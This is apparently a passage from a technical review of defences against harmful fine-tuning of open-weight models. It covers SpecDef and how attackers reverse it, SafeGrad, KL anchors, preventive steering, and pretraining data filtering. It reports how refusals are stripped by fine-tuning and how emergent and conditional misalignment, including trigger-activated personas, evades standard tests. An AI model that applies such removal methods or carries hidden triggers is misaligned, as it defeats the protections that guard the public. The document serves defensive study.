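An example with two directions shows how selectivity can arise. Suppose the ordinary data have variances 0.01 and 1, and the harmful data have variances 1 and 0.01. Both tasks start with κ = 100. If θ stretches the first direction tenfold, κ falls to 1 for the ordinary task and rises to 10,000 for the harmful one. If the two datasets had the same covariance, any change to θ would affect both tasks equally. Data on dangerous biology and ordinary biology may well have similar covariances, which would make it hard for a defender to slow one task without slowing the other.

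Results on image classifiers were mixed. Zheng and colleagues immunized ResNet18, a standard image model, against learning to identify cars. This multiplied κ for the harmful task by 2.4 and for the original task by 0.7, but accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. With a vision transformer, the factors were 7.9 and 0.3, and accuracy rose by a percentage point. The theory doesn't cover an attacker who also trains the frozen part of the model.

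In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen and colleagues point out that the inequality above is only an upper limit on the remaining error, so a large κ allows slow training but doesn't guarantee it. Their method, BECON, also tries to make the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that early steps achieve little. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Raising the condition number alone cut the harmfulness score from 23.9% to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone cut it to 10.4%, and doing both cut it to 3.7%.

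This protection didn't last when the attacker controlled the training. After five passes over purely harmful data, the BECON model scored 1%, compared with 13% for RepNoise and 43% for TAR. After 100 passes, all three scored between 52% and 56%. Raising the learning rate also defeated BECON, which is consistent with Rosati and colleagues' earlier argument that merely flattening the loss lets an attacker take larger steps.

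### The limit theorem

SpecDef can make curvature as high as the defender likes, so one might hope to make fine-tuning arbitrarily expensive. Rosati and colleagues proved that the attacker's cost grows far more slowly than the defender's multiplier. Let M be the largest singular value among the protected model's weight matrices. For any whole number k, an informed attacker can obtain a model with the same outputs whose largest singular value is at most

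M^(1/k)

and which is at most about k times as large. If M is one million, doubling the model's size brings it down to 1,000, and a sixfold increase brings it down to 10. Raising M a further tenfold, to ten million, only means that the attacker needs a sevenfold increase to reach 10.

A second theorem extends this beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, do not greatly magnify signals. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so any defence that depends on unlimited curvature must act through them and is open to the same reversal. The proof is for a plain feed-forward network, though the paper argues that the result carries over to transformers under mild further assumptions. The attacker needs to know or guess what kind of defence the model has. The paper excludes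 attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch or distil one, since they could get a capable model without fine-tuning the protected weights.

The team then measured how much larger and slower the model became when the defence was undone. They protected one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with α as high as one billion, and after a slight increase in model size the biology score again passed 60% within 130 steps. In a harder test, they protected every layer of a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct. Undoing the defence then required a model about four times larger for an α of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

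These delays are short in absolute terms. Fine-tuning removed the unprotected model's refusals within ten steps, and ten steps at 7.5 seconds each take 75 seconds. A tenfold slowdown would matter much more for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but even then it would mainly stop people with small budgets.

The theorem also describes what is sufficient for an attacker, so an attack that needs less compute may exist. The paper describes such an attack as unlikely in general, but concedes that SpecDef is not designed to hide its changes and is not secure against someone who recognizes them. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue that an informed attacker can reverse the known function-preserving changes with negligible compute. It seems safer to assume that this applies to SpecDef as published.

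### Safety without an adversary

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to remove the safeguards, from a security regime with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. They recommend controlling the speed of training only in the safety regime, where it could prevent someone from removing refusals by accident or stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that a badly designed reward encourages. In the security regime, it would deter attackers with little skill or money but not, for example, a state developing weapons.

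Even in the safety regime, SpecDef makes most sense for models that developers expect people to run without further fine-tuning. A company that tried to fine-tune a protected chatbot for its own customers would see training fail. That is better than losing the refusals without noticing, but the company would still have no fine-tuned chatbot and would probably look for an unprotected model. The paper suggests that later versions might tie the slowdown to particular kinds of data.

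### Does the theorem cover every weight-side defence?

The paper is inconsistent about how broadly its result applies. The main text states that any open-weight method that maximizes training time on unsafe goals is subject to the attack. An appendix states that the framework does not rule out earlier defences as a class, and the measurements there support this narrower claim. Models defended with RepNoise, RMU, TAR and several other methods had singular values close to those of the original model. Those defences do not work by inflating curvature, so a theorem about reversing that inflation doesn't apply to them.

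These methods have a different weakness. Rosati's team found signs that they leave the harmful loss flat in the directions that matter, and designed an attack to exploit that. RepNoise and RMU had withstood the recovery tests at a low learning rate, but the new attack broke them at that rate after 26 and 23 steps, respectively. Raising the learning rate works about as well as the attack, but the experiment suggests why the methods' resistance depended so heavily on that setting.

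An experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues may explain why trained defences don't reach the high-curvature weights that SpecDef constructs directly. They took a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and trained it to increase its curvature while keeping its outputs the same. Across 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, no run came close to the solutions that simple rescaling produces. They call the approach self-defeating because the defender has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent works badly. The network had two layers, so the result is only suggestive for language models. If it carries over, a defender has to choose between high-curvature weights that are easy to construct but easy to reverse, and trained-in defences that slow fine-tuning much less.

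The theorem also doesn't cover defences that aim for something other than slow training. SEAM tries to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability. Removing knowledge changes what the model can do, so an attacker who reversed a rescaling would still have a model without that knowledge. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in October 2026 that removing knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*).

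### Changing the architecture or restricting access

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple propose changing the model itself so that training it takes much more memory but running it takes little extra. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces each feed-forward block with a much deeper stack of narrow layers that has about the same number of weights and is trained to give nearly the same outputs. Training has to store the activations of all these layers to compute gradients, whereas a network producing an answer can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

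They show that the resources needed for ordinary fine-tuning grow at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the width of the original layers and r is the width of the narrow ones. This assumes that activations take up most of the memory and that the locked model learns from as few examples as the original. In tests on Qwen3 models and models they trained themselves, none of their adaptive attacks, including LoRA and attempts to convert the new blocks back into ordinary ones, made fine-tuning efficient again.

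The developers ran those tests themselves, and earlier defences also looked strong until outsiders tried to break them. DLR-Lock also slows harmless fine-tuning, and the locked model needs custom software to run at close to its original speed. The protection could also be short-lived, because anyone who recovers an ordinary model from a locked one can share it.

For security against determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues suggest research on tools from outside machine learning, though they test none of them. Hardware attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running, so a developer could release weights that work only inside approved programs. Functional encryption lets someone compute a permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the data. Compilation could turn a model into a program from which its weights are hard to extract. All three would limit what people can do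 with the weights they download, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

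## How can a fine-tuning run be constrained, and at what cost?

Hardened weights have to withstand whatever learning rate, data and objective an attacker picks, but whoever runs the fine-tuning job can control those choices. A company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' models to learn the task they paid for, while still refusing harmful requests and picking up no unrelated bad behavior.

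### Gentler training settings

The simplest way to constrain a fine-tuning run is to choose its training settings more carefully. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the safety a model loses when fine-tuned on harmless data is due to poorly chosen settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a public set of about 14,000 harmless instructions, and then sent the model harmful requests. With ordinary settings, 16.0% of its answers were unsafe. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches per update and the number of passes over the data. The best combination reduced unsafe answers to 4.6% and raised the model's score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

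The better settings also made other models safer, cutting unsafe answers from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a Phi-3 model. They helped less against jailbreak prompts, where the Llama model's unsafe answers fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The Llama model also became more cautious, and its compliance with complex but harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 74.8%. Finding good settings also takes many trial runs.

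To avoid that search, Kim and colleagues average the weights as training proceeds:

θ_avg(t) = η θ_avg(t−1) + (1 − η) θ(t)

where θ(t) stands for the weights after step t and η sets how much of the old average to keep. This cut unsafe answers to 2.7% and left compliance with harmless prompts at 80.0%. The team's explanation is that averaging retains the original model's safety. That is doubtful if the formula is complete. With η at 0.25, the value that gives this result in their comparison of settings, the weights from ten steps earlier count for less than one part in a million. A smoother path through training may explain more. A direct penalty on how far the weights move did little, lowering unsafe answers to 14.4% after training on Dolly and not at all after training on Alpaca.

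### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can damage more than a model's refusals. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such a model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A customer could cause this accidentally by training on a dataset whose flaws nobody noticed.

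Gentler training settings seem to help less here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow run and found no strong run that behaved better in general while fitting the training data equally well. A provider could stop the run early, but then the customer's model wouldn't have learned its task.

### The KL anchor

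A KL anchor adds a penalty to the training objective for drifting away from the original model:

L = L_task + λD

L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. D is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and the tuned model on the same data, and λ is the weight of this penalty. With LoRA, computing D needs little extra memory, because running each example again with the adapter switched off gives the original model's probabilities.

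Suppose that the next token either begins a refusal or begins a harmful answer. The original model refuses with probability 0.9. A harmful training example pushes the other way, until the tuned model refuses with probability 0.1. Then

D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. Meanwhile the training loss on this token has fallen from −ln 0.1 to −ln 0.9, a saving of 2.20 nats. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.18, so the change pays off easily. At λ = 2 the penalty is 3.52, more than the change saves.

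Even so, a weight of 2 doesn't hold the model where it was, because training can go part of the way. If D measures the divergence from the original model to the tuned one, as in the sum above, the total loss is lowest when the probability of the harmful answer is

q = (1 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ)

With an anchor weight of λ = 0.1, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 10% to 92%. It still rises to 40% at λ = 2, and keeping it to 20% would take λ = 8.

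The formula has no term for harm, so the penalty is the same whether a customer wants to replace one of the model's confident habits with a harmless new one or to remove its refusals.

LDIFS, a related method, applies the penalty to the model's internal activations:

L = L_task + λ‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖²

where x_θ joins the tuned model's activations at selected layers, for every token, into one long vector, and x_θ₀ does the same for the original model. It comes from research on how fine-tuning makes models forget concepts they already knew.

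### Guarding the opening tokens

If ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, an anchor could be strong there and weak everywhere else. Qi and colleagues, who found that pattern, built such an objective. For the token y_t at position t, they replace the usual loss with

−(2/β_t) log σ( β_t log [π_θ(y_t) / π_aligned(y_t)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), π_θ and π_aligned are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give the token, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

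w_t = 2 / (1 + r^β_t)

where r is the tuned model's probability for the token divided by the original model's. This mirrors the fading weight in NPO, except that the pressure fades as a new token becomes more likely.

The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. In the one-token example, the harmful token's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so r is 9. The weight is then 0.5 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 after that. Training therefore barely changes the second to fifth tokens but changes later ones almost as usual.

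| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. On summaries and database queries, constrained fine-tuning scored within two points of ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's score from 25.5% to 41.7%, but constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, which is about a quarter less improvement. The constraint did not lower Gemma's score on the same task.

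Qi and colleagues expect that attacks designed around the method may get past it. Their tests also concern refusals, which appear at the start of an answer. Subtly bad medical advice can start with the same five tokens as good advice, so this constraint probably does less to prevent emergent misalignment.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, intervene at each training step. They assume that the provider has a small set of trusted safety examples. The method computes one gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and one on the safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, an update that helps the customer's task would hurt safety. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

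g′ = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

and updates the weights with g′ + ρg_safe, where ρ is usually 1.

For example, a model with two weights might have g_user = (3, −4) and g_safe = (0, 2). Adding the gradients gives (3, −2), and a small step against that direction would increase the safety loss. The projection turns g_user into (3, 0), and adding g_safe gives (3, 2). A small enough step against this direction reduces both losses.

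SafeGrad's safety loss is also a KL anchor, but it applies only to the safety examples, which leaves the model freer to change on the customer's data. It also needs very few examples. With ten, 4.6% of the tuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% when the team instead trained on sample refusals for the same ten requests.

In the main test, Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, some of which were replaced with harmful questions and answers. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were unsafe after fine-tuning.

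| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

Mixing in safety examples worked well only while harmful data was rare. SafeGrad held steady as the harmful share grew, but lowered task accuracy by about half a percentage point. It also used nearly four times as much compute as plain fine-tuning, measured in GPU memory multiplied by time. A version that trains on sample refusals, and so needs no reference model, used about twice as much compute as plain fine-tuning. It left 11.7% of answers unsafe when a fifth of the data was harmful. Mixing alone left 32.7% unsafe, so both the projection and the KL loss seem to contribute.

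These conditions favoured the defence, because the safety examples and the harmful ones came from the same collection. Yi and colleagues' choice of judge may also have distorted the figures. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and two of their three tasks were classification tasks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that models they had trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often answered safety questions with a single letter or word, and that Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. This problem is less likely to affect the result on school mathematics, which requires longer answers. On that task, SafeGrad cut unsafe answers from 33.2% to 3.8%.

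The projection changes little when the data is harmless. The cosine between the safety and task gradients averaged 0.02 on a clean dataset and −0.16 on an entirely harmful one, so this kind of conflict can't easily explain why harmless data erodes refusals. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which uses a different safety loss, reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Its method picks at random which gradient to correct. This interferes less with the customer's task, but safety gives way in about half the conflicts.

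### Screening data and adding to it

A provider can also change the data instead of the training objective. Screening removes bad examples before the run starts, but it can miss harmful intent spread across examples that each look innocuous. It also doesn't stop harmless data from weakening refusals, though some harmless datasets do far less damage than others. Kim and colleagues found no unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from the ORCA dataset, but 16% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18% after Alpaca. ORCA resembled a publicly available safety dataset slightly more than the others did, but all three resembled it so little that the team doubts this explains the difference. Providers can't yet predict this damage from the dataset alone, so they have to test the tuned model.

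Interleaving adds examples instead of removing them. The provider spreads ordinary, well-behaved conversations through the customer's data, and the extra cost is proportional to the number added. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for a better choice than a random sample. They first trained several models to be misaligned, using datasets other than the customer's. Then they scored each candidate example by

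s = (loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

where each loss covers only the example's answer, and the small number ε keeps unusually low losses from dominating. Suppose one answer has a loss of 0.5 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, and another has losses of 2.0 and 3.0. The gap is the same, but ignoring ε, the first scores 2 and the second only 0.5. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the aligned model and poorly to the misaligned ones, so training on it should pull against misalignment.

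Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the tuned models less coherent on general questions. The team therefore dropped answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

### Supplying the bad trait from outside

Two other methods push the model towards bad behaviour during training and remove the push afterwards. Like Security Vectors, they rely on the weights changing less when something outside them already fits the bad examples.

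Inoculation prompting influences the model through the text of its prompt during training. Kaczér's team replaced the model's usual system prompt with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." for training and removed that instruction afterwards.

Preventive steering puts it in the activations. The provider has the original model answer a set of questions under an evil prompt and under a helpful one, and takes the difference between the average activations at some layer l:

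e_l = mean(h_l, evil answers) − mean(h_l, helpful answers)

During fine-tuning, the provider adds a multiple of this "persona vector" to the activations:

h̃_l = h_l + αe_l

and sets α back to zero when the run ends.

### Comparing the constraints on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They used four narrow datasets, each with 6,000 subtly harmful examples: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through the data, then asked the models 24 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for alignment and coherence. They also asked 30 new questions from each dataset's field to see whether the models had learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

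The table averages the results over the four datasets. The interleaving runs added 5% more data.

| Constraint | Broad misalignment, 7B | Incoherent answers, 7B | Narrow behaviour learned, 7B | Broad misalignment, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 4.5% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
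| KL anchor (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% |
| Preventive steering (α = 5) | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 0.6% |

On the 7B model, averaged over the datasets, preventive steering cut emergent misalignment by 96.6% and selected interleaving cut it by 94.3%. LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength tested.

In the column for narrow behaviour, Kaczér's team count it as a success if the model still learns to give bad legal advice, because this stands in for any unusual behaviour a customer might want to teach. By that standard, the KL anchor and preventive steering interfere too much. A provider who doesn't want to sell a model that gives bad legal advice might prefer them because of that interference.

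The authors conclude that selected interleaving is the best option overall, but the results on the larger 32B model support this less strongly. On that model, selected interleaving was only slightly better than a random sample overall (4.5% against 5.2%), and slightly worse on legal and security advice. It was clearly better only when the team added 50% more data. The 32B results may be the fairer test, because the team chose each method's strength by trying several on the 7B model. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so small differences may be chance.

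### What the constraints cost on harmless tasks

To test whether a constraint blocks harmless learning, the team invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ swap meanings. On the easiest version with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score from 0% to 30%, but with the KL anchor it stayed at 0%. On two harder versions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 34% and 38%, while the anchored model scored 1% and 0%. None of the other methods hurt performance much. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the anchored model outscored the ordinary one, 48% to 37%.

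The one-token sum would not predict such a complete failure at a penalty weight of 0.1. Papers may differ in how they average the penalty over tokens and in which direction they measure the divergence, so the same weight can have quite different effects in two implementations. A provider would have to tune the weight on its own system.

A more realistic task, answering reading questions in Faroese, gave the opposite result. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in post-training data. The original model answered none of the questions with an exact match. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 41.6%, the KL anchor to 44.6% and preventive steering to 48.8%. One possible reason for the difference is that the Faroese answers are phrases from the passage, so the original model may already have given them some probability. In the swapped arithmetic, it presumably gave a different answer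 a high probability. How much the anchor limits learning in practice depends on how often customers' tasks resemble the arithmetic, which is an open question.

Preventive steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, rewarding correct answers, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
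| With preventive steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
| With a KL anchor, weight 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With a KL anchor, weight 1 | 61.3% |
| With 5% interleaving | 91.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |

With α at 5, the strength used in the other experiments, the trained model was much worse than one with no training. A strongly steered model may write few answers that earn a reward, so it has little to learn from. The evil system prompt did not cause this damage, perhaps because it disturbs the model less.

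Every method needed little extra compute. The KL anchor, LDIFS and inoculation prompting added very little to a run. Computing the persona vector took less than one GPU-hour and only has to be done once per model. Selected interleaving requires the provider to score a whole pool of examples with several models, but the provider can reuse the scores for every customer.

### Misalignment that returns

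Constraining one fine-tuning run doesn't constrain the next. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL anchor, but it came back after minimal further training without the anchor. They suggest that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one narrow field and is a more stable solution, so training tends towards it without a constraint. A provider would therefore need to apply the anchor to every later run on the same model.

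Misalignment can also return while a constraint is still in force. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise only the parts of the model's activations that seem to cause the problem. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, and compare the original model with a deliberately misaligned one. They look for features that make the original model misbehave when they turn them up, and make the misaligned model behave better when they turn them down. For Llama-3.1-8B, they settled on 20. The penalty is

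L_block = Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

where z_k is the strength of feature k in the tuned model and z_k⁰ its strength in the original. For features that misalignment weakens, the difference runs the other way. The model can change these features freely in the safe direction, and all other features in any direction.

Across six kinds of narrow training, such as bad financial advice, BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models followed their narrow training about 4% less often. In the paper's own comparison, BLOCK-EM offered a better balance than the KL anchor, inoculation prompting or preventive steering. Its penalty on 20 well-chosen features worked, whereas LDIFS, which penalises all changes in the activations, achieved nothing. This suggests that the choice of features matters, though the two tests used different models.

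But those results come from a single pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze every layer after the penalized one, so changes in later layers can't be the only cause. A new search at the same layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalizing those too kept misalignment lower. Longer training seems to produce misalignment through features the penalty doesn't cover, so this constraint is safest for short runs.

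It is also unclear how easily good data can repair a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Both the bad behaviour and the good behaviour a provider replaces it with may therefore be easier to change than they looked.

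### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

The most serious objection to data-based methods is that they may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models looked almost normal on the standard questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%.

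The team then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but misaligned answers rose to 22.3% and 31.2% for models trained on 20% insecure code. The models had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled the insecure code in their training data, which the team calls conditional misalignment.

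In a second experiment, the team trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, though this was about ten times its rate without the prompt. These answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

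Inoculation prompting left a different kind of trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to adopt Hitler's identity when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Training it with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character reduced this to 1% or less in most runs, but using the same prompt in testing raised it to nearly 100%. Even a prompt that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the identity. The wording of the inoculation prompt matters a great deal, since a different one worked much better and only prompts very close to it brought the identity back.

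These experiments trained models on answers that other models or people had written. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. To get closer to those conditions, the team trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions that it had generated itself under the inoculation prompt. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer caused misalignment, but the exact prompt still did in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. Training on self-generated answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

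The team tested only ordinary mixing, so we don't know whether selected interleaving leaves the same gap. They still consider the methods useful because they often eliminate misaligned answers to everyday prompts and make them rarer even when a trigger is present. But a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that the misalignment is gone. A provider that runs the fine-tuning job has the customer's dataset and can use it to write test prompts that resemble the training data.

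## What does filtering the pretraining data achieve?

Constraints on fine-tuning apply to a model that has already learned whatever was in its pretraining text. Filtering that text is meant to keep the model from ever learning certain dangerous knowledge, so that there is no hidden knowledge of that kind for later training to uncover.

Perfect filtering would meet Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, because the weights can't depend on a fact that nothing in the training text states or implies. But a real filter has to find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions, and it will miss some and discard many harmless ones.

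### How Deep Ignorance chose what to remove

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. The researchers came from the AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They filtered the data in up to two stages, aiming to produce models that lacked the biology knowledge that the WMDP-Bio benchmark tests.

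To make a keyword list, Llama 3.3 70B picked out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its appearances were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data.

Documents with two or more terms could then go to a classifier, a small language model the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to recognize the unwanted material. The expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge can also appear in other kinds of text, so the team had another model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles.

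On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list flagged 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strong filter uses the list alone and deletes everything it flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Annealing is a final phase of training on higher-quality and more specialized text. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed only 4.96%.

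Each model trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models had the same amount of training. The most compute-intensive filter, which used the classifier in both phases, needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

### What the filtered models didn't learn

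Models can guess many WMDP-Bio answers from the options alone. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models got at least half of the questions right without seeing the questions themselves. O'Brien's team removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also used a cloze format, which shows the model one answer at a time and compares how probable it finds each. Random guessing scores 25% in this format too.

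| Filter | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

On the cloze questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they beat guessing by roughly half as much as the unfiltered model did. Some of that margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, since dropping 405 questions can't remove every clue. Lack of practice at such tests doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, because extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each.

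The abstract reports no observed damage to unrelated abilities, which is nearly right. The strong filter lowered the general average by half a point and the MMLU score by 1.7 points, though MMLU includes some biology questions. The weak filter raised the average, but almost all of the gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. Each score comes from a single model, so differences this small could be due to chance.

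All these models were weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the 868 questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. O'Brien's team had limited money and trained the models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio. A stronger model might learn more from the dangerous text that a filter misses, or work out more from the harmless text that remains.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

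The team then attacked each model four times by training it on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. Each attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attacks throughout, more than ten times longer than the best defences added after pretraining. The longest of the earlier tests they list for comparison ran for 3,000 steps.

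A filtered model that resists an attack can still learn something from the attacker's text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing this safeguard at under $100 if the attacker already has suitable data, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

The team got a clearer result when it repeated the attack with harmless Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, while the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which leaves a model's original weights in place. The articles didn't supply the missing biology, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

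Filtering did worse against one other kind of tampering, in which the researchers altered the models' internal activations. Scores on the multiple-choice questions rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not, so the researchers suspect that the attack found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when a user supplies it. O'Brien's team tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the excluded papers. Each model answered them twice, once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had not learned these facts, but they could still understand text about the subject and did well when given the abstract.

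Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, made the models bad at using the abstract, because it disrupts how they process dangerous biology wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards were also more resistant than models with only one to prompts that contained worked examples and to changes in their activations. But the combination was at best slightly better than filtering alone at resisting fine-tuning.

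No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the information that the filter removed.

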